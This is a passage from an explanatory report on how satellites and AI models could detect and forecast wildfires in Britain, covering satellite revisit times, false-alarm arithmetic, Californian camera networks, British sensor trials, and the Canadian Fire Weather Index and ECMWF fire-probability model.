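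A pixel of that shape covers about 2.5 square kilometres, and the 10-metre fire would warm it by less than 2 K. Warming it as much as the 10-metre fire would warm a VIIRS pixel would take about 1,800 square metres of flame burning at once. LSA SAF released the product as a demonstration while scientists were still checking its accuracy, and did not fully guarantee its availability. A control room would want firmer assurances on both before relying on it.

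Slides by the Sentinel-3 Validation Team (2026) show that Sentinel-3, a pair of European satellites, detects far more fires than the geostationary imagers do, most of them small. The European Space Agency (ESA) article *Sentinel 3 provides faster data for Europe fires* attributes the shorter delivery time in the table to a change in how the satellites send their data to the ground. ESA describes this as a gain for central and southern Europe, so British users may still have to wait the full three hours.

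A fire that starts at 3.30 on a summer afternoon shows the trade-off. VIIRS passes over at about 1.30 am and 1.30 pm solar time, which is about 2.30 by British clocks in summer. It therefore misses the fire by about an hour, and the same satellite may not return until 2.30 the next morning. Overlapping orbits and other satellites can shorten the wait, though not reliably to minutes. Meteosat will scan the area within ten minutes and its data will usually arrive 20 minutes later, but the fire may still be too small to detect, and somebody may well have dialled 999 by the time it is large enough.

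Meteosat is therefore better suited to following a large fire than to finding a new one. *Leveraging MTG-FCI fire observations for event-based fire behavior monitoring* (Paugam, Filippi and colleagues, 2026) uses Meteosat's observations, taken every ten minutes, to estimate how much energy a fire is releasing and how fast it is spreading. These estimates would help an office with one spare helicopter decide which fire to send it to.

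Some countries and companies are filling the gaps with their own satellites. ESA's *From rapid mapping to predictive wildfire intelligence* describes thermal satellites from the German company OroraTech that add observations in the afternoon, when fire activity often peaks and other satellites leave a gap. Greece has a dedicated system designed to scan the whole country twice a day. Britain could buy something similar, but even four or five extra passes a day would leave hours between observations.

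### FireSat

FireSat is the most ambitious attempt to combine fine detail with frequent images. Earth Fire Alliance, an American non-profit, leads the programme. Muon Space builds and operates the satellites, and Google's research arm helped design them, according to Google Research's *FireSat*. Google.org, the company's charitable arm, helps fund the programme. The government has not said whether the AI unit will use FireSat data.

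By July 2026, FireSat had launched four satellites: a pilot in March 2025 and the first three operational ones on 7 July (Muon Space, 2026). The Governor of California (2026) said at the time that the new satellites would start delivering wildfire data within months. The full constellation of more than 50 satellites is planned by 2030.

Muon Space says the sensors can detect fires as small as 5 metres by 5 metres. Google (2025) compares that to a classroom, while the Governor of California talks of fires as small as a schoolyard, which would be much easier to detect. The 5-metre claim is physically plausible. FireSat's pixels are 50 metres wide directly below the satellite, according to a July 2025 announcement carried by Business Wire, so a fire of that size would fill 1% of a pixel. At the temperatures in the worked example, it would make the pixel's 4-micrometre signal about 19 times as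 strong, compared with only 1.3 times in a VIIRS pixel. But this assumes a hot fire and a clear sky, and pixels get larger towards the edges of the 1,500-kilometre strip each satellite covers.

The company also says its sensors can see through smoke and clouds. Infrared does pass through smoke much better than visible light does, but the water droplets in thick cloud absorb it, so the claim about clouds can be true only where the cloud is thin or broken.

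Early results from orbit are encouraging but limited. FireSat's pilot satellite collected more than a million images in its first year, and in the summer of 2025 it picked up a small roadside fire in Oregon that other satellites watching the region had not detected. That detection shows the sensor can find a fire that others miss, but not how often FireSat itself misses fires or raises false alarms, and Muon Space's announcement gave no figures for either. Comparing a whole season of detections with fire service records would test this.

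For Britain, the number of satellites matters more than the smallest fire they can detect. FireSat's three operational satellites will pass over each fire-prone region at least twice a day, which is no more often than a single VIIRS satellite. If the passes are 12 hours apart, the average delay between a fire starting and the next pass is six hours. Muon Space aims for hourly passes by 2029, which would cut the average delay to 30 minutes. The full constellation is meant to pass every 20 minutes, which would cut it to 10 minutes. In the 2027 season, FireSat could give Britain some much sharper pictures, but it would not provide continuous monitoring.

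### What hides a British fire

Cloud is the most obvious problem. CIRA's *VIIRS Active Fire Quick Guide* (2022) explains that the VIIRS algorithm skips cloudy pixels, which leaves parts of its maps unchecked for fire. A moor under cloud could therefore be burning even if the map shows no fire there. Broken cloud can also prevent a detection, because the algorithm labels a pixel "unknown" if it can't find enough clear neighbouring pixels for comparison.

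Geostationary satellites cope better with cloud because they scan the same area again ten minutes later, when the gaps in the cloud have moved. They still miss some fires. Sofiev and Kouznetsov cite a study of the Brazilian Amazon in which cloud reduced a geostationary satellite's fire count by 11%.

Wilfrid Schroeder, who led the work on the VIIRS algorithm, told NASA in 2019 that the dry conditions that help fires start and spread also tend to bring less cloud, which makes fires easier to detect from space. Satellites can therefore probably detect fires much better in a dry month like July 2026 than in a typical British spring.

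Smouldering peat fires are hard for satellites to detect even under clear skies, because most of the heat stays underground and the surface may be only fairly warm. Suppose a peat fire heats 100 square metres of the surface to 350 K (77°C). That would raise the temperature a VIIRS pixel records at 4 micrometres by less than 0.1 K, far too little to register as a hotspot. Air Quality News' *The fires satellites can't see* reports a similar problem in northern forests, where scientists need field work to find out how much carbon-rich soil has burned below ground. Commanders will likewise have to send people to check whether a peat fire is out.

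Many British fires are also short. If a grass fire starts at 4pm and a crew puts it out by 8pm, the whole fire can happen between two VIIRS passes. Large fires are easier to catch because they last longer, although by the second or third day people already know about them without a satellite. In 2026, satellites could observe 17% of large UK fires for more than three days, up from 1% in 2025, according to Sky News figures carried by Roch Valley Radio.

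### How many UK fires do satellites catch?

The most direct evidence comes from *MODIS-detected fire regime in Great Britain* (2013) by Julia McMorrow, a specialist in satellite mapping at the University of Manchester. She compared MODIS hotspots with 19 days of fire service records for England in spring 2011. The satellites missed 92% of the significant vegetation fires that crews had attended, because of cloud or smoke, or because the fires were small or short.

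MODIS detected a larger share of fires in Scotland, but still too few to serve as an alarm system. *Points and polygons* (McMorrow, 2016) cites a comparison in which MODIS missed at least half of the fires in the Scottish records.

Both comparisons used MODIS. VIIRS pixels cover about a seventh of the area, so the share should be higher today, but it may not be much higher. Smaller pixels help detect faint fires, but not fires that burn when the satellite isn't overhead. *Deep Learning for Wildfire Risk Prediction* (2024), a review, cites a comparison with ground records in Turkey in which MODIS and VIIRS each detected fewer than 3.5% of fires smaller than a hectare. In the United States, MODIS detected between 3.5% and 23.4% of fires, with higher rates for larger fires.

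These rates are much lower than the worldwide averages from Sofiev and Kouznetsov, who put the chance of detection at 78% for MODIS and 88% for VIIRS. Those averages are for powerful fires, while British crews spend much of their time on small ones. Anyone selling a detection system to the AI unit could honestly quote either kind of figure, so the unit should ask which fires the seller counted.

A satellite could miss nine in ten vegetation fires and still record most of the land that burns, provided the fires it missed were small. McMorrow's figures for Great Britain show that almost half of these fires burned less than 5 square metres. Fewer than 1% burned more than a hectare, but those accounted for over 96% of the damaged area. Such a satellite would be good enough for mapping damage but not for early warning, because every large fire starts small and the useful time to find it is before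 it spreads beyond a hectare.

The fire service records also have faults, which make the comparison harder. They give each fire's location as a single point, which may be where the engines met rather than where the ground burned. McMorrow's slides include a fire near Torside in the Peak District in May 2011 that the national system recorded as burning less than 0.2 hectares, while a map of its edge gave about 36 hectares.

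The Scottish Government's *Scottish Fire and Rescue Service (SFRS)* analysis of wildfire records found a similar pattern when it matched 125 incidents to burn scars in satellite images. The recorded size class was wrong for 72 of them, and the records usually understated the burnt area. Crews also don't attend every fire. *Regional variation in fire weather controls the reported occurrence of Scottish wildfires* notes that gamekeepers and land managers in the uplands have historically been reluctant to call them.

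A wrong location or date can make a real detection look like a miss, so the true share in England may have been somewhat above 8%, but it is unlikely that satellites were detecting most fires. Luo, Vandaele and Williams at the University of Exeter are working with the Met Office on finding small fires in satellite images. In *Wildfire detection from satellite images*, they call this "a critical capability currently lacking in the UK".

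Satellites also detect a lot of heat that doesn't come from wildfires. On 14 March 2016, VIIRS marked 39 hotspots in Great Britain. McMorrow judged that 34 were vegetation fires and five were false, including one caused by greenhouses on the Isle of Wight. Nikonovas started with 87,000 VIIRS detections in the UK between 2012 and 2023 and kept only 23,000 after removing those from places that were mostly built-up, bare or under water. Many of the removed detections came from industrial sites that VIIRS detects repeatedly. Comparing a furnace with neighbouring pixels can't rule it out, because it really is hot. To avoid sending a warning about it, the unit would need other information, such as a land-use map or the site's past detections.

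## How does AI separate real fires from false alarms?

An image model scores how much each picture looks like fire or smoke, and raises an alarm if the score is high enough. A national system would check hundreds of thousands of empty hillsides a day, so false alarms would soon outnumber fires even though good models rarely mistake an empty hillside for a burning one. Working systems therefore check the first alarm against something else, such as a later image, another sensor or a person's judgement.

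### From labelled pictures to an alarm

Scientists wrote the VIIRS hotspot test by hand, as a set of fixed limits. A trained model works out what to look for from examples, in roughly these steps:

1. People go through thousands of images and draw a box around any smoke or flame. Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues (2024), in *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection*, had five volunteers label each image, so that one person's slip would not decide the label.
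2. The model guesses where the smoke is, compares its guess with the label and adjusts its internal settings to bring the next guess a little closer. The developers hold back some fires to test it on later.
3. In use, the model gives each camera frame, or each tile cut from a satellite image, a score between 0 and 1.
4. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.
5. A person looks at the image and decides whether to act. In California the cameras send a message to a dispatch centre, where staff verify it, according to the trade publication GovTech.

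Tower cameras look mainly for smoke, because trees and ridges often hide the flames. *Exploring State-of-the-art models for Early Detection of Forest Fires* (2025) gives such cameras a range of up to 15 kilometres. At that distance, smoke from a new fire is hard to identify because it is faint, has no firm outline and looks a lot like fog. Ordinary cameras may miss it entirely at night, so some towers also carry thermal cameras.

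Satellite models go through the same steps with more wavelengths. *Harnessing Self-Supervised Deep Learning and Geostationary Remote Sensing* (2025) used one to outline smoke and flames in images of California's Park fire in July 2024. Its outlines scored 0.83 for smoke and 0.70 for fire on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match with areas marked by hand. The model also detected thick smoke that existing satellite products had mistaken for cloud. This is evidence that AI can map a fire, but it doesn't show whether AI can find a new one, because the Park fire was already enormous by then.

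### What a second look adds

Smoke keeps rising from one spot, while a cloud drifts across the frame and a reflection fades as the sun moves. Comparing images over time can therefore remove many false alarms. SmokeyNet, a model trained on camera images from Southern California, compares two consecutive frames to detect smoke, according to *Fighting Fires from Space* (2025). Cloud and haze still caused many of its false alarms.

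*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) tested a fire detector on 49 short videos, 24 of them with fire or smoke. When the detector judged each frame separately, it raised false alarms on 13 of the 25 fire-free videos (52%). When a detection had to appear in several frames and pass some extra filters, false alarms fell to one video (4%), and the detector still caught 23 of the 24 fires. Because the test set was small, the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

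General-purpose AI models gain less from a second image. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, tested six of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 196 camera frames from 17 Californian fires. From a single frame, the models found between 51% and 64% of the smoke. With an earlier, clear frame for comparison, they found 55% to 74%, but four of the six also raised more false alarms. After the researchers noticed that the time between the two frames gave away the answer and fixed this, the average gain in smoke found was only about 6 percentage points. A simple program that looked for any difference between the frames did little better than chance, because something is always changing on a hillside and the model has to recognise what the change is.

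A camera provides a second image in about a minute, but a satellite can take from ten minutes to 12 hours. Software can check a record of past detections immediately, so for satellites that record is more useful than the next image.

### Ten fires in a million tiles

Suppose a system checks a million tiles a day, about enough to cover the UK four times in one-kilometre squares, and ten of them contain a fire. The model has a recall of 95%, so it raises an alarm for 95% of the fires. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also raises an alarm for one in every thousand tiles without a fire.

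- Real alarms: 10 × 95% = 9.5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.1% = about 1,000

Precision, the share of alarms that are real fires, is 9.5 out of 1,009.5, or about 0.9%. The model classifies 99.9% of the tiles correctly, so a seller could honestly advertise 99.9% accuracy even though about 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

The general formula, with recall r, false-positive rate f and a share p of tiles that contain fires, is:

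precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Because p is so small here, f must also be tiny. For half the alarms to be real, the model could raise only one false alarm in about 105,000 fire-free tiles.

Precision also changes with the season, so a supplier's trial of the same software would show much higher precision in July than in June. At the rate of wildfires in England and Wales in July 2026, about 15 a day, the same model would have a precision of about 1.4%, compared with 0.05% at June's rate of about one every two days.

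Raising the threshold is the easiest way to cut false alarms, but it also makes a detector miss more fires. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) tested one detector on 4,306 images. Raising its threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced its false-positive rate from 2.4% to 0.7%, but increased the share of fire and smoke images it missed from 4.3% to 17.3%. If the change had the same effect on the model in the example, its false alarms would fall to about 290 a day, but it would miss two fires in ten, and its precision would still be under 3%.

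A second check separates real fires from false alarms much better. The table is based on the assumptions that a second sensor confirms 90% of the fires the model has flagged and 1% of its false alarms, and that a human checker keeps 95% of the real alarms and rejects 99% of the false ones.

| | Real fires flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Model with a higher threshold | 8.0 | 290 | 2.7% |
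| Model, then a second sensor | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Model, then a second sensor fooled by half the same things | 8.6 | 500 | 1.7% |
| Model, then a human check | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |

The fourth row shows why the choice of second sensor matters. Two heat sensors pointed at the same hot roof will probably both report a fire. A satellite and a smoke camera make a better pair, because a hot roof gives off no smoke, and fog, which can look like smoke on camera, isn't hot.

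One person could also check 1,000 alarms in a little over eight hours, or about one shift, at 30 seconds each. But the alarms would not arrive evenly, and many would come on hot afternoons when staff are busiest. Dumitru and Spînu also cite research showing that people's attention drops markedly after a fairly short time watching video, so 99% may be too high for the end of a shift.

### Why test scores don't predict service

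The false-positive rate of 0.1% was also generous. When Sandireddy set the thresholds of two small public detectors so that each would miss about 5% of fire and smoke images, their false-positive rates were between 1.2% and 3.0%. At a million tiles a day, even 1.2% would mean 12,000 false alarms daily. With a target of 1% missed, the rates rose to between 7% and 22%. Some images with faint smoke scored zero, so no useful threshold can detect them.

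The detectors met the 5% target overall because they caught nearly every image with both fire and smoke, but they found only about 92% of the images with smoke alone. This weakness matters for early warning because a new fire seen from a distance usually shows only smoke.

Sandireddy's images show many kinds of scene, and some of those without fires look like fires, so a detector tuned for one hillside might do better. But Lostanlen and colleagues cite a study that got similar results on Portuguese images of wildfire smoke. Its model found 80.4% of the smoke, with a false-positive rate of 1.13%. Lostanlen's team collected images from a network of about 130 cameras in the western United States, which together take 187,200 pictures a day. With the same false-positive rate, a model checking all of them would raise about 2,100 false alarms a day, or 16 per camera.

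Precision is the least useful test result for judging how a system will perform in real use, because it depends on how many fires the researchers included in the test set. Smoke appears in 89% of the still images that Lostanlen's team released, while a camera on a moor might go a month without recording any. *Operational evaluation of data-driven forest fire forecasting models* (2026) found a similar problem with software that predicts fires. The model that ranked last on the usual test set raised the fewest false alarms when the researchers ran it daily across a whole region. The AI unit could easily buy the wrong product if it chose by test scores alone.

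### California's cameras in service

The best-documented network is ALERTCalifornia, led by the University of California, San Diego. On its page *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion*, the state fire agency, CAL FIRE, credits the network's more than 1,300 AI-equipped cameras with alerting the agency to 3,600 fires, more than half of them before anyone called 911.

That total leaves out the fires the cameras didn't find, but 2024 figures that a CAL FIRE official gave to GovTech include them. There were 7,553 wildfires in the agency's area that year, and the cameras detected 1,668 (22%). They detected 636 (38% of the fires they found and 8% of all the fires) before the first 911 call.

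The 2024 figure is close to the 40% that CAL FIRE gave CBS News during the system's first months in 2023. It is harder to reconcile with the running total of "more than half". For that total to be right, the cameras must have detected at least 60% of their fires outside 2024 before callers reported them. The cameras may have improved that much, or the agency may have changed how it counts.

All these numbers come from the agency that uses the cameras. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) gives an outside estimate of the cameras' reach. It mapped 817 fires from 2024 and found that half started within 10 kilometres of a camera and 93% within 32 kilometres. These percentages are upper limits on what the cameras could have detected at those ranges, because the calculation assumes that a camera never misses a fire within range. The paper argues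 for a network of drones instead, so it is not a neutral source. CAL FIRE told CBS News that the cameras can see about 70 miles (110 kilometres) by day, but recognising a thin new column of smoke at that distance is much harder than seeing a ridge.

Figures for false alarms are harder to find in the published results. The best one comes from the 2023 pilot, which ran at six of CAL FIRE's 21 dispatch centres. In nearly two months the system raised 128 alerts before any 911 call, and 77 of them turned out to be fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires?* (2023). That 60% precision is far above the 1% in the worked example, probably because the network filtered its raw alarms before counting them as alerts. The other 51 alerts were unconfirmed, which is less than one a day and a rate a dispatch centre could manage.

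Most of the reported lead times are best cases. The Los Angeles Times reported that the pilot's alerts sometimes came more than 20 minutes before the first call. Microsoft says the system has spotted a fire as much as 2.5 hours early. *AI-powered camera in Corral Canyon strengthens wildfire detection* (Burke, 2026) reports that Microsoft helped improve the software and committed $5 million to the network in October 2026. A buyer would learn more from the median lead time, including fires that a caller reported first.

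Pano AI, which sells a similar service in 17 American states, says its technology detected 725 US wildfires in 2025, according to OPB's *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (2026). The company's analysts check possible smoke before an alert goes out, which reduces the fire service's work. Nobody can calculate the system's recall or precision from that count without also knowing how many fires the cameras missed and how many alerts were false.

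### Putting the alerts together

American responders now receive alerts from cameras, satellites, aircraft and callers, so they also need to know which alerts concern the same fire. Microsoft says ALERTCalifornia's software compares views from several cameras to confirm a fire's location. The software then sends dispatchers text messages, automated phone calls and on-screen alerts, according to GovTech. Pano AI combines its camera feeds with satellite data. *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) reports that federal agencies also fly drones to find hotspots and map fires.

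AI helps the US Wildland Fire Service sort satellite data and "separate noise from reality", according to its intelligence chief, Jason Fallon, quoted in *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026). Fallon also said such a system might lack important information, for example that the people at the end of a road have no car and will need help to leave. Caltech's *mITRAR* (2026) describes a platform in development that is meant to combine data from many sources for responders. The platform's designers are asking firefighters what they need from it.

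This kind of work would suit the UK's unit. Although the Whitehall office has no cameras on the moors, it could match a satellite hotspot with a 999 call and a camera alert, then send the control room one message instead of three.

### What would be different in Britain

Maps and past detections can filter out most steelworks, refineries and greenhouses. Sun glint and hot roofs are less predictable because they depend on the weather and the time of day. Glint usually disappears as the angle of the sun changes, so the next Meteosat image is often enough to identify it. A roof may stay hot all afternoon, so a map is more useful for identifying it.

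Land managers legally burn heather on moorland in the colder months and into early spring, when wildfires are also common. These are real fires, so an alert would be correct, but the model couldn't learn from images which ones had permission. The unit would need to know where and when people planned to burn. If estates registered each burn in advance, software could withhold the alert unless the fire spread beyond the registered area.

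Low cloud causes both false alarms and missed fires. The fire-free images that Sandireddy's detector rated most likely to show fire included a foggy forest and clouds over mountains, both of which would be common sights for a camera in the Pennines. Cloud can also cover the camera and hide a real fire. The worst fire days tend to be dry and clear, which helps, but control room staff may have stopped trusting the system by July if it raised repeated false alarms through a damp April.

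The shortage of labelled images of British fires will probably take longest to fix. Lostanlen's team used images from France, Spain and the United States, and pictures of Californian hillsides give a model few examples of heather, bracken or fires behind terraced houses. *Generative AI for Enhanced Wildfire Detection* (2025) found that computer-generated smoke differed too much from real smoke for direct use of the artificial images to be practical. Fire service records could supply labels for satellite images, but a model trained on them would reproduce their errors in the size and location of fires.

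Lostanlen and colleagues ran an existing model with a very low threshold, saved every image it flagged along with those from 15 minutes before and after, and had people label the results. This gave them images of real smoke and, just as usefully, of clouds and reflections that the model had wrongly flagged. Britain could use the same method to build its own collection in one or two summers with a few dozen cameras, provided there were enough fires in view.

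The Californian results on 911 calls may not apply in Britain either. The Los Angeles Times noted that AI detection is most useful in remote areas, where few people are around to report smoke. Near Stourbridge on a summer afternoon, someone is likely to see a fire and report it within minutes. The cameras have the best chance of spotting a fire first on empty moorland, or at night if they can detect heat.

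### British trials

British organisations have tried several detectors, mostly on a small scale. In 2023 the National Trust, a conservation charity, agreed to put 50 sensors on Marsden Moor in West Yorkshire, as Envirotec's *National Trust to deploy wildfire sensors in a UK first* (2023) reported. The solar-powered devices detect gases from a fire and use a small AI model to reject false alarms. They can locate a fire to within 50 metres, according to RCR Wireless' *Dryad Networks gets UK wildfire detection gig with National Trust*.

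It is unclear how well the sensors worked. The National Trust's *Our work to protect Marsden Moor from fires* lists patrols, a barbecue ban and plans for calling in a helicopter, but doesn't mention the sensors. It credits volunteers who watch the moor on warm evenings with stopping dozens of potential fires and calling 999 early. Digital Watch's *UK researchers test robotic dogs and AI for early wildfire detection* reports that West Yorkshire's fire service, which covers the moor, said it doesn't use AI for wildfires but does use drones and mapping tools. The robots in that article belong to a University of Bradford research project.

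In a week-long test in Cornwall in 2024, a large drone and three smaller ones found and approached several small fires that crews had lit for them, Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service reports. Lancashire's firefighters had earlier filmed fires with a thermal camera to help develop the software, according to Imaging and Machine Vision Europe's *Thermal imaging enables fire fighting drones*. This footage is one of the few sources of British training data. Finding fires that are certain to be there is a fair first test, but it can't show how often the drones would raise false alarms over weeks when the moor has no fires. Routine use also needs approval from regulators, according to the University of Bristol's *University researchers help develop AI-powered drones to prevent wildfires*. *Welsh wildfire risk to be assessed by aerial drone technology* (Stubbs, 2026) reports that a team at Cardiff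 University is developing drones with thermal sensors for Wales.

The most useful results may come from an 18-month trial on a heath in Surrey. Surrey Wildlife Trust's *Using tech to keep fire risks in check* describes the trial, which began in April 2026 on commons owned by the Ministry of Defence. Battery-powered sensors high in the trees detect infrared from flames and alert land managers and emergency responders. They record no pictures or sound, so they raise fewer privacy concerns than cameras. The trial will cover two summers on a site where people often start fires. If the partners log the time of every alert and first 999 call, as well as any fires the sensors missed, the AI unit would have British figures for precision, recall and lead time by the end of 2027.

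## Can AI forecast where fires will start and how they will spread?

AI can forecast when and in which districts fires are likely, up to about ten days ahead, but it can't predict the exact spot where someone will start one. Predicting how a fire will spread still depends mostly on older methods, which researchers have only recently adapted to British vegetation.

There are several kinds of fire forecast. A danger forecast rates how fierce a fire would be if one started. An occurrence forecast gives the chance that a fire will start in a given area on a given day. A spread forecast estimates where the edge of a fire that is already burning will be in, say, two hours. The Met Office publishes a danger forecast, and its limits explain much of the interest in AI.

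### From the weather to a danger number

The Canadian Fire Weather Index is one of the most widely used danger ratings in the world. It needs only four measurements, taken at noon: temperature, humidity, wind speed and the past 24 hours' rain. de Jong, Wooster and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration and evaluation of the Canadian Forest Fire Weather Index (FWI) System*, describe how the calculation works:

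1. Three moisture codes track how dry the dead material on the ground is, with higher numbers meaning drier. The Fine Fuel Moisture Code covers surface litter. The Duff Moisture Code covers the loose, half-rotted layer beneath. The Drought Code covers deep organic soil and large logs, which take about 52 days to lose two-thirds of their spare moisture.
2. The Fine Fuel Moisture Code and the wind speed give the Initial Spread Index, a measure of how fast a fire could move.
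3. The Duff Moisture Code and the Drought Code give the Buildup Index, a measure of how much fuel is available to burn.
4. The Initial Spread Index and the Buildup Index together give the Fire Weather Index, a measure of how intense the fire's front could be.

Wind strongly affects the Initial Spread Index. In the equations that the Canadian forester C. E. Van Wagner published in 1987, the index is proportional to e^(0.05039W), where W is the wind speed in kilometres per hour, so an extra 14 km/h doubles it.

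The table applies those equations to two imaginary days with the same wind and equally dry litter.

| | April, after a dry week | August, in a drought |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 20 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Fine Fuel Moisture Code | 90 | 90 |
| Initial Spread Index | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Duff Moisture Code | 10 | 40 |
| Drought Code | 50 | 300 |
| Buildup Index | 13 | 60 |
| Fire Weather Index | 13 | 27 |

The April day scores half as much because the deeper layers are still wet. Foresters developed the index for Canadian pine forests, where those layers feed the fire. The lower score makes much less sense on a British hillside in spring, where fire spreads through dead grass and the tops of the heather.

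### What the Met Office index is for

The Met Office Fire Severity Index, which began in 2002, forecasts the final Canadian number up to five days ahead for England and Wales and sorts it into five levels. Its narrow purpose is to show when bodies such as Natural England must suspend the public's right to walk on large areas of open land, granted by the Countryside and Rights of Way Act 2000. They must do so when the fire risk is exceptional, which is level 5 on the index, according to the Met Office's *UK and global wildfire causes and impacts*. The Met Office's *Fire Severity Index (FSI)* states that the index "does not predict when or where wildfires will start".

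Level 5 has to be rare because closing a whole moor to walkers is drastic. The Met Office based the level 5 threshold on conditions in 1976, 1995 and 2003, when fires were widespread, and worked down from there to set the lower levels. In summer, level 5 starts at an index value of 52.4 everywhere.

Fire services, though, need to know when the danger is unusual for their own area. De Jong and colleagues calculated that the index exceeded 56.0 on only 1% of summer days in south-east England, while the equivalent value in western Scotland was 1.6. The Met Office index doesn't cover Scotland, but the wetter parts of Wales and northern England have a milder version of the same problem, as their worst days can be rated "low" or "moderate".

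The researchers proposed rating each 2-kilometre square against its own past weather instead. They tested both methods on 2 May 2011, when 66 wildfires were burning in Great Britain. A square counted as fire-prone under the Met Office index if it was rated "high" or above, and under the local ratings if its value was in the top 10% for that square and season.

| | Met Office index | Local ratings |
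|---|---|---|
| Share of Great Britain rated fire-prone | 67% | 82% |
| Share of the 66 fires in those areas | 71% | 88% |

On the researchers' measure of skill, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the local ratings scored 0.22 and the Met Office index 0.08. Neither map would have helped much in choosing where to send a fire engine. The local ratings covered 82% of the country and included 88% of the fires, only six percentage points more than expected from shading the same area at random.

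That was a hard test, because nearly the whole country was dry. The index is more useful for telling a bad week from an ordinary one. In 61% of wildfires between 2010 and 2012, at least one of the six Canadian numbers was in its local top 10%. If the six numbers varied independently, this would happen on 47% of days. They tend to rise together, so the true share of days must be lower than 47%, and the fires therefore did cluster on unusually dry or windy days.

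### Heather, gorse and the spring peak

Canadian fire-weather index values usually peak in summer, but most British fires on moorland and rough grass happen in March and April. Nikonovas compared satellite fire detections with the plants' yearly cycle. The daily rate of detections was five to six times higher on rough grassland, and nearly four times higher on heather, when the plants were dormant than when they were greenest. Some detections early in the year were legal burns, which exaggerate the contrast, but fire service records also show a spring peak.

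The explanation is the living plants, which the index leaves out. In early spring there is little green growth among the dead grass, and heather is short of moisture after a cold winter. Then new growth comes through and the fire risk quickly falls. Nikonovas cites Swedish experiments suggesting that the grass fire season is effectively over once living grass makes up 10 to 20% of the fuel. This may partly explain why crews in England and Wales attended only 17 wildfires in the very warm June of 2026. A severe drought can raise the risk again by drying out the living plants, as happened in 2018.

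Heather and gorse pose another problem, because researchers have struggled to establish how the moisture in these shrubs relates to the way they burn. De Jong and colleagues called for large experimental fires to find out. They also found that in spring the Fine Fuel Moisture Code was the best guide to fires on grass and heath, while the Drought Code had almost no predictive skill. Forecasters could partly address the problem by giving more weight to the fine fuel code in spring, which would need no new data.

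### Towards a British danger rating

*Toward a UK fire danger rating system* (Clay, Belcher and colleagues, 2020) reported that the UK still had no danger rating system fit for purpose, and introduced a four-year, publicly funded project to lay the groundwork for one. The research led to FireInSite, a free website. Users drop a pin on a map, and the site predicts how fast a fire there would spread, how long its flames would be and how intensely it would burn. *Wildfire preparedness in the UK is decades behind others* (Little, 2026) calls it the UK's first fire behaviour prediction system. FireInSite is based on more than four years of measurements of British vegetation, and practitioners have used it in operations since 2025.

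The measurements matter because fuel moisture can vary considerably across a single moor. Little, Kettridge and colleagues sampled heather at 36 sites across the North York Moors and found that the differences in moisture affected how simulated fires behaved (*Cross-landscape fuel moisture differences impact simulated fire behaviour*). A commander relying on one moisture value for the whole moor could therefore misjudge how a fire will behave.

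According to Little, user feedback and validation showed that FireInSite was a success in the extreme seasons of 2025 and 2026, but Little gives no error figures. Without them, it's hard to know how far a commander should trust a predicted flame length.

The national rating system doesn't exist yet. The University of Manchester's *Building a unified response to wildfires* describes discussions with the Met Office and government about how the research could contribute to a "national roadmap" towards one. New Zealand already shows the day's fire danger on road signs. Britain has a tool that describes a possible fire at one point on the map, but no daily rating that takes account of what is growing there. The better forecasts that MHCLG and the Met Office promised in October could fill that gap if they do more than present the existing index in a new way.

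### ECMWF's Probability of Fire model

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Reading, has gone furthest in using AI to forecast fires. Since 2023 it has run a model called Probability of Fire, which estimates the chance that satellites will detect a fire in each square of a global grid. *Global data-driven prediction of fire activity* (Di Giuseppe, McNorton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model works.

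The model uses about 20 inputs in three groups. The weather group contains temperature, humidity, wind and rain. The fuel group covers the amount and moisture of living and dead vegetation. The ignition group includes lightning. It also includes population, roads and towns, because people cause most fires and usually need a way to reach the places where they start them.

The researchers trained the model to predict fires using more than two decades of detections by MODIS, the older NASA instrument. They marked each square, 9 kilometres across, as having a fire on any day when MODIS detected one there. The software, XGBoost, then built a series of decision trees. Each tree sorts the squares by simple tests, such as whether the dead leaves are drier than a certain level, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors.

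The result is a probability, usually very small. A square that has one fire a year should get about 0.3% on an average day. Around 3,000 such squares would cover the UK. If each had a 0.3% chance, the country should expect nine fires that day, although each square would be 99.7% likely to have none. The forecast is therefore far more useful for deciding how many crews to have on duty than which square to watch.

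Di Giuseppe's *From fire danger to fire activity forecast* reports that by June 2026 ECMWF was running the model daily at resolutions of 9 kilometres and 1 kilometre, forecasting ten days ahead. The training data now also include VIIRS and three geostationary satellite systems, so the current version should have learned from more small fires than the version in the 2025 paper.

### Better data or a more complex model?

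Di Giuseppe and colleagues trained versions of the model on different groups of data, then averaged several measures of forecasting skill.

| Data used | Loss of skill compared with using everything |
|---|---|
| Weather only | About 30% |
| Ignition only | About 30% |
| Fuel only | About 15% |
| Any two groups | 3–7% |

Of the types of data tested alone, fuel data performed best, partly because they already reflect much of the weather. Leaf dryness, for example, depends on the rain and heat of the past weeks.

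Using a more complex model helped much less. XGBoost clearly beat a random forest, a simpler method that averages many separate trees, but a neural network did no better than XGBoost. Enlarging the random forest from 50 trees to 200 raised its average score from 0.77 to 0.78, and doubling the neural network's layers from two to four raised its score from 0.83 to 0.84. A British forecaster with a limited budget should therefore spend it on measuring vegetation before buying a more complex model. But the standard neural network had only 48 units in its hidden layers, which is tiny by current standards, so a large model that processes whole maps and sequences of days might still do better.

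ECMWF's *Scientists present new ML tool for improved fire prediction* (2025) reports that including all the data improves the model's skill by up to 30%. That figure compares the full model with versions that had less data. The paper gives no equivalent figure for the model's advantage over the Fire Weather Index.

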